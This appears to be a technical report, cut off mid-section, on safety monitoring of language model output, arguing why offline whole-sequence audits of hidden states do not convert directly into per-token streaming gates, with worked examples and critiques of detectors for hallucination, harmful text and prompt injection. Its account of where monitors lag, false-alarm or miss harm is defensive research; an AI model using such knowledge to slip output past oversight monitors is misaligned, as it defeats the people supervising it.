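# Offline and streaming safety monitoring of language models: why an audit of the whole sequence does not simply become a per-token gate

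## Two ways to monitor a language model's output

Safety monitoring of a language model means checking the text it produces and stopping, withholding or reporting whatever breaks a safety policy. An operator can check a response once, when it is finished, or repeatedly as the model writes it. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper on moderating text as it is generated, most deployed guardrails work on complete text. However, chat products often show text as the model produces it, so the user may read a response before the check on the complete text returns a verdict. Adapting a check that works well on finished responses to run after every word takes a good deal of extra work. The difficulties lie in what the check computes, what an unfinished text can reveal, how much computation the repeated checks take, and how errors add up over hundreds of decisions.

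### How a model produces text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Before then, the rest of the answer does not exist yet, and a second run from the same point could end differently.

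Each prediction passes through a stack of layers. The three open models studied in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) have 32 layers each. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for the current token, called the token's hidden state. In the Llama and Qwen models used in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), each vector holds 8,192 numbers, so a 500-token answer produces about four million numbers at a single layer.

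Reading this table takes little extra compute, because the model has to produce it anyway. Shu, Li and Xue (2026) argue in *Stop Early, Spend Less* that it already contains the signal a moderator needs, whereas running a separate moderation model after generation doubles the compute used for inference. In the usual design, the hidden state of token 180 depends only on the prompt and tokens 1 to 180. A monitor can therefore collect the table row by row as the text appears, but at token 180 it still lacks the other 320 rows.

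Products show text early because long answers take time to generate. By default, OpenAI's API returns a response only when it is complete. OpenAI's guide *Streaming API responses* explains that with streaming turned on, developers can display the beginning of a response while the model generates the rest. It also warns that streaming makes moderation harder because partial text may be more difficult to evaluate. OpenAI's moderation scores for a response arrive only after the full output.

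### The offline audit and the per-token gate

Write H(t) for the hidden states of the first t tokens, stacked in order, and T for the length of the finished response. An offline audit computes one number S from the full stack and compares it with a threshold c:

flag the response if S(H(T)) > c.

An offline audit gives each response one score and one verdict. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) pools an answer's hidden states into a single vector, measures its distance from a vector for the source documents, and flags the answer if the distance is too large. It tests whether the documents support the answer, not whether the answer is harmful. Researchers often collect the hidden states after generation. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), a study of model reasoning, describes generating the complete text and then running it through the model again to save the vectors. An audit of this kind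 need not use the generating model. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) takes its token vectors from a separate embedding model and sums prediction errors over the whole prompt and response before applying a threshold.

A per-token gate is a stopping rule. After each token it computes a score g from the prefix, the part of the response that exists so far, and it halts the response at the first alarm:

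stop at the first t for which g(H(t)) > λ.

If the alarm never goes off, the response runs to its end. *Kelp* (2025) takes the growing stack of hidden states as input, while other gates read the prefix as text. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define their monitor the same way, with a single threshold λ for every position. Their signal measures safety, so the alarm goes off when it falls below the threshold. The gate cannot revise an alarm based on later text. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, treat a response as unsafe from the moment it first triggers the alarm in their company's streaming guard.

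A fast audit still cannot work as a per-token gate if it needs the whole answer. LatentAudit adds only 0.77 milliseconds per query, and its paper calls it real-time, but it pools over the answer up to and including the end marker, so it cannot give a verdict until the answer is complete.

Two other common checks are easy to confuse with these. A prompt filter examines the user's request before the model answers, so it cannot detect anything that goes wrong afterwards. A guard model run on finished text is a separate model that classifies the response as safe or unsafe. It runs at the same stage as the offline audit, but its input is the text rather than hidden states. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models with a generative version that judges complete responses and a streaming version that checks the prompt and then classifies each token as it arrives.

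| Check | Input | Time of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | the user's request | before the first token |
| Guard model on finished text | the text of the request and the response | once, after the last token |
| Offline audit | hidden states of all the response's tokens | once, after the last token |
| Per-token gate | the prefix, as hidden states or as text | after every token |

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places monitoring schedules on a scale from one call at the final token, T, to T calls, one per token. Its own guard is in between, with one call at the end of each sentence.

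### A 500-token example

Suppose a user asks how toxic a common pesticide is. The answer opens with a caveat about safe handling and some ordinary facts about exposure. At token 180 it begins to explain how to make a toxic compound, and it continues doing so until token 500. Lenin and colleagues mention a similar drift, from a harmless question about pesticides to a synthesis route several paragraphs in, as a case that checking the prompt alone cannot catch.

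Token 180 is the onset, the first point at which the response becomes unsafe. A perfectly accurate offline audit flags this answer, but only after token 500. If the product streams its output, the user has already seen all 321 unsafe tokens by then. A gate that raises its first alarm at token 200 has a detection delay of 20 tokens, and the exposure window, the unsafe text that a user can see before the monitor acts, shrinks to about the same length. A gate that fires at token 90 is harder to grade. The response later becomes unsafe, but at token 90 it contains only a caveat. The same alarm would interrupt a harmless answer that opened the same way.

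The example's length is ordinary. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with word-level labels. Its harmful responses average about 416 words, and roughly a third of those words are labeled harmful. The example's late onset of harm is less typical, at least in data collected for training guards. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the first training set of Lenin and colleagues contain any safe text before the harm starts. When harm begins at the first token, a guard can do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. That approach doesn't work when harm starts late, so a late onset better tests whether a monitor follows the text.

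### How to score a monitor

For example, a monitor might check 1,000 finished responses, 100 of them unsafe, and flag 120, of which 90 are unsafe. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of unsafe responses that it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Some papers on monitoring, including the one by Schirmer and colleagues, call recall "power". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 0.82; many papers print it as 82. The false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that the monitor flags, here 30 out of 900, or 3.3%.

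All four numbers depend on where the operator sets the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen unsafe response a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. LatentAudit's main result is an AUROC of 0.942 on a set of biomedical questions.

A gate's false-positive rate can be measured per token or per response. The per-token rate is the chance that the gate flags one safe token. The per-response rate is the chance that it flags a safe response anywhere, which is what a user notices, since a single alarm ends the answer. Schirmer and colleagues define false alarms per response. They measure delay as the fraction of the sequence that the monitor has processed when it raises an alarm. This is a reasonable measure of computation saved, but it doesn't show whether the harm had already begun. Counting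 tokens from the onset of harm, as in the pesticide example, shows this directly.

The response-level scores do not measure when an alarm comes. De Negri and colleagues demonstrate the problem on responses that fall into a repetition loop and run until they hit the length limit, rather than on harmful responses. A rule that flags only the last token of any response that reaches the limit attained an almost perfect AUROC, although its alarm always comes too late to serve as a warning. They also compared several probes, small classifiers that read the generating model's hidden states, at the same layer of one model. The probes had practically equal AUROCs, yet one of them flagged more than three times as large a share of the 256 tokens before the repetition began as the others did. A high AUROC on finished responses is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will make a good gate.

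### The argument in four premises

The case against running an offline audit as a per-token gate, just as it stands, rests on four premises:

1. The audit's statistic depends on the whole sequence.
2. Its value on a prefix is not the verdict on the response.
3. Recomputing it at every token costs too much.
4. A threshold set for one decision per response fails when a gate applies it hundreds of times.

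S depends on the whole sequence because its input is H(T), which does not yet exist at token 180 of the pesticide answer. An engineer can still compute S on the 180 rows that do exist, but the correct verdict on a prefix can differ from the correct verdict on the full response. At token 179, for example, the prefix is safe although the response is unsafe, and improving the audit cannot remove that difference. At token 250, an average over the hidden states still mixes 179 harmless tokens with 71 harmful ones. Li and colleagues describe a related problem with guard models trained only on complete responses. These guards judge fuller text better, so they tend to stop harmful answers late when a developer applies them to prefixes.

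An audit that has to start afresh at every token processes 1 token, then 2, then 3, and so on. For a 500-token response, this adds up to 125,250 token readings, about 250 times the 500 that a single pass needs, and that multiple grows in proportion to the length of the response. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to guards that re-encode the text at every step. Of the four premises, this one looks the easiest to challenge, because some statistics never need to start afresh. A running average, for example, takes one addition per token.

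An audit's threshold can produce many more false alarms when a gate applies it at every token. If an audit wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and a gate makes independent errors at the same rate on each token, the gate would interrupt 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, of safe 500-token responses. Real errors are far from independent, because neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text, so the true figure should be lower, but it can still be high. On StreamSafe, the benchmark that accompanies SentGuard, the guard model WildGuard-7B scores an F1 of 95.4 on finished responses but flags 45.15% of the safe ones at the end of at least one sentence. A per-token gate would make many more decisions than that test, which made one per sentence. Some of the false alarms presumably come from the guard misjudging unfinished text, which falls under premise 2, so the figure does not isolate the effect of repeated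 checks.

Any one of the premises can be false while the others hold. With unlimited computing power, the objection about compute would disappear, but prefixes would still be ambiguous. A statistic that takes little compute to update can still need a new threshold. This report therefore tests each premise separately below, including against audits that are easy to convert into per-token gates.

Even if all four hold, it follows only that an operator cannot apply S and c unchanged to every prefix and expect the accuracy that the audit had on finished responses. Conversion may still be possible. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that a guard for finished text must accumulate evidence of risk as it reads, so its hidden states already contain the signal that a streaming guard needs. They decompose those states into many sparse features, use labelled finished responses to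 pick the features (typically 32) that best separate safe from unsafe, and monitor a weighted sum of them at every token. This requires no token-level labels. The resulting monitor has an average F1 of 84.3 on three response benchmarks, compared with 77.7 for the original guard.

That result is a counterexample to "impossible", though a narrower one than the averages suggest. The streaming version's whole lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scores 88.8 and the original scores 63.2. The original is ahead by two to four points on the other two benchmarks. Fang and colleagues also replaced the statistic and gave the new one its own threshold, rather than running the old verdict on each prefix.

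## What an audit of the whole sequence computes

An offline audit reduces H(T), the table of a response's hidden states, to one score. Row t of the table, written hₜ, is the hidden state of token t, and d is the number of columns. Published methods reduce the table in very different ways, and most were designed to detect something other than harmful text.

### A three-token example

Take a response with three tokens and two numbers per token:

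h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (0, 1), h₃ = (1, 1).

The simplest summary is the mean of the rows, (2/3, 2/3). It gives their average position but not how they spread out. For that, an audit can compute the second-moment matrix, a d-by-d table that holds the average product of every pair of coordinates:

M = (1/T) (h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h_T h_Tᵀ).

Here the average square of each coordinate is 2/3 and the average product of the two coordinates is 1/3, so M has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3).

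An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For M, the eigenvalues solve (2/3 − λ)² − (1/3)² = 0, which gives 1 and 1/3. The direction (1, 1), along which the rows have most of their length, has eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 1/3. In general, one large eigenvalue and many small ones mean that the rows lie mostly along a single line. INSIDE, a hallucination detector that Yu and colleagues use as a baseline for LatentAudit, feeds eigenvalue features of hidden states to a simple classifier. In their tests on biomedical questions, INSIDE has an AUROC of 0.908 and LatentAudit has 0.942.

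Shuffling the three tokens would not change the mean or M. An audit built on these two quantities therefore reflects word order only to the extent that the hidden states already do.

### Detectors of unsupported answers and wrong tool calls

LatentAudit, which compares an answer with its retrieved source documents, takes the answer's hidden states at one middle layer (layer 16 in Llama) and selects eight tokens by TF-IDF, a score that favours words frequent in this text and rare in others. The mean of those eight rows is a vector v. A small separate encoder turns the documents into another vector, and a linear map converts that vector to the same length as v. Call the result r. The audit's score is the Mahalanobis distance between the two:

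D = √((v − r)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − r)).

Σ is a covariance matrix, estimated on 200 calibration examples, which records how much each coordinate usually varies and which coordinates vary together. The distance uses the inverse of Σ, so a deviation counts for more in a direction that normally varies little. Suppose v is the example's mean, (2/3, 2/3), r is (1/3, 2/3), and the coordinates vary independently. The two vectors differ by 1/3 in the first coordinate. The distance is 1/3 if that coordinate has a variance of 1, and about 3.3 if its variance is 0.01.

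Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with the answer "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality." When the document reports a significant reduction in mortality, the distance is 3.2. When it reports no effect, the distance is 7.8, well above the threshold of about 5.4.

The main test used 2,000 examples for each of three question sets, half of them faithful and half hallucinated. The researchers made the hallucinated half by replacing the retrieved documents with contradictory ones. This label is only a proxy for hallucination in practice, where a model may invent a claim even when given the right document. Missing evidence is harder to detect than contradiction. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two documents, the AUROC for telling faithful answers from partly supported ones was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the model. The paper also labels partly supported answers inconsistently.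 The stress test counts them as answers the audit should flag, but the list of worked examples marks one such flag as a false positive.

The headline AUROC also depends heavily on the linear map, which Yu and colleagues fit to the calibration examples. Without it, the AUROC falls from 0.942 to 0.648. The paper's phrase "zero-training" therefore understates what the method needs, although 200 examples is a small number.

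A different family of audits uses attention as well as hidden states. In each layer, a token's new vector draws on a weighted average over itself and the tokens before it, and several parallel units called heads each compute their own weights. For one head, the weights form a T-by-T matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j and every row sums to 1. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, treats this matrix as a graph with tokens as its nodes. The method makes the weights symmetric, W = (A + Aᵀ)/2, combines the heads, and forms the graph's Laplacian,

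L = D − W,

where D is here a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of W. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0. The next one, the Fiedler value, is close to 0 when the graph almost splits into separate groups.

In the three-token example, suppose tokens 2 and 3 each place a weight of 0.4 on every earlier token and the rest on themselves. An edge of weight 0.2 then joins every pair of tokens. L has 0.4 on the diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else, and its eigenvalues are 0, 0.6 and 0.6.

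Noël computes four measures at each layer, of which the Fiedler value is one. Another, smoothness, compares the hidden states of connected tokens:

smoothness = 1 − (Σ Wᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²) / (λ_max Σ |hᵢ|²),

where the upper sum runs over pairs of tokens and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of L. For the example this is 1 − 0.8/(0.6 × 4), or 2/3. To get the remaining two measures, the method rewrites the hidden states as a mixture of L's eigenvectors. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the mixture spreads over them, and the high-frequency energy ratio is the share that falls in the upper half.

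A tool call is an AI agent's request to outside software. Noël tries to detect calls that have a valid format but are wrong, for example because they name a function that doesn't exist. Noël tested 1,000 calls from each of three models. The best AUROC was 0.900, for Mistral 7B with five features combined. Noël could choose from four measures at every layer and set the thresholds on 50 to 100 held-out calls, so some of the winning combination's lead may be luck.

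The paper gives more prominence to its finding that smoothness at a single layer catches 98.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong calls (213 of 217). But at its precision of 23.6%, the detector has to flag about 900 of the 1,000 calls to catch that many, including roughly 88% of the correct ones. That precision is only slightly above the 21.7% of all calls that were wrong, and the AUROC of 0.541 is close to guessing. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. In an appendix, Noël dismisses it as a detector for one of the other models because it flags nearly everything, and the same objection applies to smoothness here.

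*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) had earlier tested a simpler rule, a threshold on the last layer's Fiedler value. It classified 71 of 80 items correctly (88.75%), compared with 60 (75%) for perplexity, with thresholds tuned separately for each subject area. Some of the study's hallucinations are fabricated sentences such as "Two plus two equals seven", which the model apparently received as input and did not write itself. False statements raised the average Fiedler value slightly in three GPT-2 models but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a rule that flags high values would tend to flag true statements in Qwen2.5-7B.

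### A detector of harmful content

Among these methods, only the one from Akrout and colleagues tries to recognise harmful text. It uses dynamic mode decomposition, a technique from fluid mechanics that models a changing system with a matrix that predicts each state from the one before. The researchers extend each token's vector yₖ with functions of its coordinates to get a longer vector zₖ, then fit a matrix A by least squares so that A zₖ approximates zₖ₊₁. They fit four of these matrices in advance, one each for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses.

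To classify a new exchange, the method predicts every next token vector with both the safe and the unsafe matrices and adds up the squared errors:

score = √(sum of squared errors, unsafe) − √(sum of squared errors, safe).

The method flags an exchange when its score is low, which means that the unsafe matrices predict it better than the safe ones. For a simplified version of the three-token example, without the prompt and the extra functions, suppose the safe matrix sends (x, y) to (y, x + y) and the unsafe matrix predicts no change. The safe matrix predicts h₂ and h₃ exactly, while the unsafe matrix has squared errors of 2 and 1. The score is therefore √3, or about 1.73, and the response passes as safe with a threshold of zero. Unlike a mean, this score depends on the order of the tokens.

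The labels are closer to the target than those in the hallucination studies because they describe the responses themselves. The two large test sets, Aegis and BeaverTails, have 12,000 samples each. The best F1 on Aegis was 73.8 over responses of any length and 77.0 over those with at least 150 tokens. On BeaverTails it was 80.0 and 86.7. The paper cites 86.8 and 87.3 for classifiers trained specifically on these datasets. A third set has 710 samples, and too few of them are long to give a stable estimate.

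On BeaverTails, part of the gain on long responses can be explained simply by the higher share of unsafe responses among them. The reported F1, recall and accuracy together imply that about 55% of all the test responses were unsafe, compared with about 68% of the long ones. A rule that flags every response would therefore have an F1 of about 71 on the full set and 81 on the long responses. Akrout and colleagues instead take the better scores on long responses as a sign that longer sequences carry a richer signal.

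Much of the method's performance also comes from the prompt. Without the response, the method still has an F1 of 83.4 on the long BeaverTails cases. An operator could run this prompt-only version before the model generates any text.

### Detectors of attacks on the prompt

Persistent homology, a tool from topology, describes the shape of a set of points. The points start unconnected, and a distance ε grows from zero. An edge joins any two points within ε of each other, and a triangle is filled in whenever all three of its edges are present. As ε grows, separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill up. A "barcode" records the values of ε at which each group or loop appears and disappears. In the three-token example, h₃ lies at a distance of 1 from both other points, so all three merge into one group at ε = 1. The last edge, between h₁ and h₂, has length √2 and completes a triangle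 that fills at once, so no lasting loop forms.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model retrieves. They summarised each barcode with 41 statistics, dropped the redundant ones, and trained a logistic regression to separate clean from poisoned inputs. The regression was perfectly accurate on the test data at every layer examined, for six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned inputs gave more scattered points and generally fewer loops.

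However, each set of points in this experiment contains the last-token hidden states of 4,096 different prompts. The classifier judges whether a whole batch of prompts is clean or poisoned, which is far easier than judging one prompt. The researchers also drew 64 batches of each kind from about 62,000 examples, so the batches must share many prompts, and the training and test batches probably do too. The paper's baseline is more informative about single prompts. A linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, separated individual clean and poisoned activations with at least 99.5% accuracy, without using topology. Fay and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to interpret the difference between the two kinds of input, and the results support that use better than an audit. An audit of one response would have to build its points from the T rows of H(T), and the perfect score doesn't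 show how well that would work.

*MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pools across layers instead of tokens. Its detector, MechAudit, takes the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer, before the model generates anything. It compresses each vector with a fixed random projection, resamples the sequence of layers to 21 depths so that models of different sizes give sequences of equal length, and adds measures such as the change from one layer to the next. After scaling these features against harmless prompts for the same model, it applies two tests. A classifier trained on known attacks checks whether the prompt resembles them, and a Mahalanobis distance measures how far the prompt lies from the harmless ones. Either test can raise an alarm, and each gets half of the permitted false-positive rate.

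The evaluation is the largest of those described here, with 117,000 records covering 40 kinds of attack and five models. When the researchers left one kind of attack out of the training data, MechAudit caught 81.1% of those attacks and flagged 0.70% of harmless prompts. Calibration to each model is essential, because recall fell to 5.0% with an unfamiliar model and an unadjusted threshold. Guo and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

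An attack on the prompt is only a proxy for a harmful response, since the model may refuse or ignore it. MechAudit's AUROC for detecting that an attack is present is 0.993. When Guo and colleagues used the same kind of internal data to predict whether the attack would succeed, the AUROC was 0.512. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) reports a similar gap in an agent built on a Qwen model. A probe trained to separate unsafe cases from all others distinguished attacked but safe cases from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Among attacked cases, its AUROC for identifying those in which the agent went on to make an unsafe tool call was only 0.629. When trained on attacked cases alone, the same type of probe predicted unsafe calls from the earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. The earlier steps therefore contained at least some of the information needed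 to predict unsafe calls, but the original labels had trained the first probe to detect attacks instead.

### What a later token changes

Premise 1 of the case against simple conversion is that the audit's statistic depends on the whole sequence. But in a causal transformer, the design behind the generating models in these studies, each hidden state depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to its own position. Attention gives zero weight to later tokens, and the other operations treat each token separately, so token 180's first-layer vector can draw only on the prompt and tokens 1 to 180. The second layer combines first-layer vectors from those same positions, and the same restriction holds at every higher layer. Later tokens therefore cannot change h₁₈₀, and the first 180 rows of the finished table match the table that a gate has at token 180, apart from rounding differences.

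A bidirectional encoder would lack this property, because a new word could change every row. This matters for audits that use a separate embedding model. Akrout and colleagues use three such models, but they describe two of them as decoders, which are causal. LatentAudit's separate encoder avoids the problem because it processes only the documents, which stay the same while the model writes.

Any dependence on the whole sequence must then come from what the audit does with the rows. The three-token example shows this if the statistics are computed once without h₃ and once with it:

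| Statistic | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1/3 |
| Fiedler value of the attention graph | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smoothness | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Distance at which all points form one group | √2 | 1 |
| Linear-dynamics score | 1.41 | 1.73 |

Every value changes although h₁ and h₂ stay the same. The mean, the second-moment matrix and the linear-dynamics score change because they pool over tokens. A new token adds a term to a sum but leaves the old terms unchanged, which is a weak kind of dependence on the whole sequence. Akrout and colleagues note that their score can cover a single sentence or an entire passage. Its scale, however, depends on length. If the average squared errors per token stay at u for the unsafe matrix and s for the safe one, the score after n predictions is √n (√u − √s).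 Because the score grows with the square root of the length, a nonzero threshold chosen for long responses corresponds to a larger gap between √u and √s early in a response.

LatentAudit also pools hidden states, but it first selects eight tokens by a score that depends on the rest of the answer. A distinctive word near the end can push an earlier token out of the mean, and repeating a word can change its rank. When Yu and colleagues replaced the eight-token mean with the hidden state of the answer's last token, the AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.884. One hidden state therefore carried much of the signal, although it came from a complete answer.

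In the attention graph, a new token can change the entries for old ones. The diagonal entry of L for token i is half the attention that it gives to other tokens plus half the attention that later tokens give to it. In the example, adding h₃ raises the entries for tokens 1 and 2 from 0.2 to 0.4. Every eigenvalue and eigenvector may then shift, along with the measures that Noël derives from them. Smoothness also depends on the whole sequence through its normalisation, which divides by the largest eigenvalue and by the total size of all the hidden states. A new token can change persistent homology too. In the example, h₃ lies between the other two points and joins them at a shorter distance than before. For these families, an audit therefore cannot store a fixed contribution from token 180.

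Premise 1 does not hold for MechAudit, whose score is final before the response begins. It also fails, for a less obvious reason, in another analysis by Fay and colleagues, which builds a set of points from a single prompt. Each point represents one coordinate of the last token's hidden state, plotted by its values at two layers. The result is a topological statistic of one token, so later tokens cannot change it. The premise is therefore too broad as a general claim about audits of hidden states. It holds for statistics that combine the response's tokens, and the obstacle it creates is much greater for graphs and point sets than for sums.

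## What an unfinished response can and cannot reveal

At token 180, a gate has the same hidden states for tokens 1 to 180 that an audit will use after the response ends. Premise 2 of the argument against simply converting an audit into a gate is that the two can still reach different verdicts, because later text can change what the earlier text means. Whether such a disagreement is an error depends on the gate's purpose.

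### Three questions about a prefix

A gate may try to answer any of these questions at each token:

1. Is the prefix already unsafe?
2. Will the response become unsafe later?
3. What verdict will the finished response receive?

If a response is harmful from its first token, a prefix and the full response get the same judgment. The judgments differ in two familiar patterns. In a refuse-then-comply answer, the model declines to explain how to make a toxic compound, then describes the process anyway "for educational purposes". A prefix that ends during the refusal is harmless, but the full answer is harmful. In a quote-then-rebut answer, a student asks for an analysis of a racist pamphlet, and the model quotes a paragraph before rebutting its claims. A prefix that ends with the quotation reads as racist text, though most policies would presumably allow the full answer.

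| Position in the answer | Already unsafe? | Unsafe at a later point? | Finished verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse-then-comply, during the refusal | no | yes | unsafe |
| Quote-then-rebut, before the quotation | no | yes, while the quotation stands alone | safe |
| Quote-then-rebut, at the end of the quotation | yes | no, once the rebuttal follows | safe |

A gate that detects existing harm is right to let the refusal pass, but one that is meant to predict the verdict on the finished response should stop it if it can.

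The same split appears in data on factual errors. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) labelled the reasoning that models write before an answer, treating each sentence as one step. For a distilled DeepSeek model, 13.7% of the steps introduced an error, 27.6% of the prefixes had gone wrong overall, and 48.3% of the final answers were wrong. The researchers then trained a probe to score each prefix. With Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.873 for judging the prefix at each step, but only 0.727 when they used the last step's score to judge the outcome of the whole reasoning. The AUROC of a simpler probe, which averages all the hidden states so far, fell further, from 0.867 to 0.611. With the DeepSeek model, both probes did better on the outcome than on the prefixes. A monitor's accuracy on one of the three questions is therefore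 a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

These labels probably understate how often a prefix and an outcome disagree, because the language model that assigned them, Claude 4.5, was guided by a check of whether the final answer was correct. Lu and colleagues also removed traces that broke their rules for how reasoning can change state, apparently including some in which bad reasoning suddenly arrives at a good answer.

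A monitor is also limited in how well it can answer questions about the future, because the rest of the response does not exist yet. Suppose 3 in 10 of the continuations a model might write from a given prefix would be unsafe. The best possible forecast is then 30%. A gate that stops every response at that prefix will interrupt seven harmless answers for every three harmful ones, however good its probe is.

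### Rules that a gate can enforce by stopping

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal rules and specifies precisely what a monitor can decide partway through a run. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies it to language models. The paper defines a check as a function that takes the history of inputs and outputs so far and returns a value such as "satisfied", "violated" or "neither yet". An output can be as small as one sentence of a response.

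Suppose a company must not ship a product before it has confirmed payment. If it ships the product first, it has broken the rule at that moment, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. Now suppose the company must eventually pay every valid invoice. No finite record violates this rule, because the company could still pay any outstanding invoice later.

Computer scientists call the first kind of rule a safety property, a technical term unrelated to harmful content. Under Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's 1985 formal definition, every run that breaks a safety property has a finite prefix after which no continuation can comply. Schneider argued in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it cannot enforce any other kind of rule. Suppose a run breaks a rule, but each of its prefixes could still have continued acceptably. If the monitor halts the run at one of those prefixes,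 it also halts the acceptable runs that begin the same way, and if it never halts, it lets the bad run through.

This result is slightly limited by the fact that every response ends. A rule that every racist quotation needs a rebuttal can be decided at the end marker, but that check is an offline audit. An operator can also set a deadline. If the rebuttal must begin within 50 tokens of the quotation, the fifty-first token without one establishes a violation, and a gate can enforce the rule exactly. However, the gate will also stop an answer whose rebuttal would have come 60 tokens after the quotation.

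Whether premise 2 matters in practice therefore depends partly on the policy. A ban on publishing a synthesis route is a safety property, because a later warning doesn't take back the route. Under this policy, if the prefix is already unsafe, the finished response will be too, although a safe prefix can still become unsafe. Under a policy that permits hateful text in a critical context, stopping early can cause a violation. If a gate halts the quote-then-rebut answer at the end of the quotation, the user is left with the racist paragraph and no rebuttal, a violation the model would have avoided by finishing. This cannot happen with a safety property, since every prefix of a compliant response also complies.

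Alamdari and colleagues separate prediction from this kind of checking. One component of their system checks whether the rule is already broken, and another estimates the risk of a future violation, for instance by sampling. A third can then change the model's input or replace its output. Halting on a forecast can prevent harm that a strict check would detect only after it had begun, but it also stops some runs that would have complied. Even the strict check relies on language models to label the text, for example by marking whether payment has been confirmed. If the label is wrong, correct logic will still give the wrong verdict.

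### Scores that can fall

Suppose an operator takes an audit's score S and threshold c and applies them unchanged to every prefix of a response. The last prefix is the whole response, so this gate stops everything the audit would flag. It also stops every response whose score rises above c and later falls back below it. The gate therefore adds false alarms but no misses relative to the audit's verdicts, though its alarms may come too late.

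If the score can never fall, there are no extra alarms. A running maximum has this property and a running mean does not. Suppose a probe gives the four tokens of a short response the scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Token | Score | Running mean | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.9 |

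With the mean, the gate stops the response at token 1, while the audit computes 0.38 for the whole response and passes it. With the maximum, both flag it, because a response is always flagged if any prefix of it is. The maximum isn't necessarily the better audit, since a single odd token is enough to flag a long harmless answer.

A gate could exactly reproduce the decision based on the full-sequence mean by waiting until no continuation can bring the mean down to 0.5 or below. With scores between 0 and 1 and a limit of 500 tokens, the scores so far must then add up to more than 250. That takes at least 251 tokens, even if every token scores 1. Without a length limit, the gate would have to wait forever, since a long enough run of zeros can bring any mean below 0.5. LatentAudit's distance and the linear-dynamics score of Akrout and colleagues can also rise or fall, so premise 2 holds for them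 too.

Some whole-sequence statistics can also work as per-token gates. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tried to predict which answers to reasoning problems were correct. One of their baselines counts the tokens in the response, because long reasoning is more often wrong. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78 for three Qwen3 models, about as good as their proposed hidden-state statistic. Because a token count never falls as a response grows, an audit that flags every response longer than 4,000 tokens can run as a gate that fires at token 4,001. Before then, the gate can't establish that a response will pass the audit, because a prefix of 300 tokens may belong to a short response or a long one.

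A detector's score can fall even if the detector uses a running maximum internally. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) transform each hidden state into a vector of learned features, keep the largest value of each feature seen so far, and pass the result to a linear classifier. The stored values never decrease, but the classifier may give some features negative weights. If a feature with a negative weight responds to signs of refusal, an increase in its value lowers the estimated chance of harm. On average, the score did drop when models that would go on to answer safely began to reason.

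A monitor's score sometimes needs to be able to fall. Lu and colleagues designed their prefix score to fall after a correction. In one of their examples, the model makes an error and fixes it, and the score returns to a low level only after several correct steps. This is sensible when nobody has acted on the reasoning yet. A gate that stopped the model at the error would have prevented the correction.

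Each new token also changes an average less as the response grows, because token 250 contributes only 1/250 of the mean at that point. Lu and colleagues improved their detection of errors in the current sentence by weighting only that sentence's hidden states instead of averaging over everything before it. This raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 across three models.

### How early a monitor can predict the verdict

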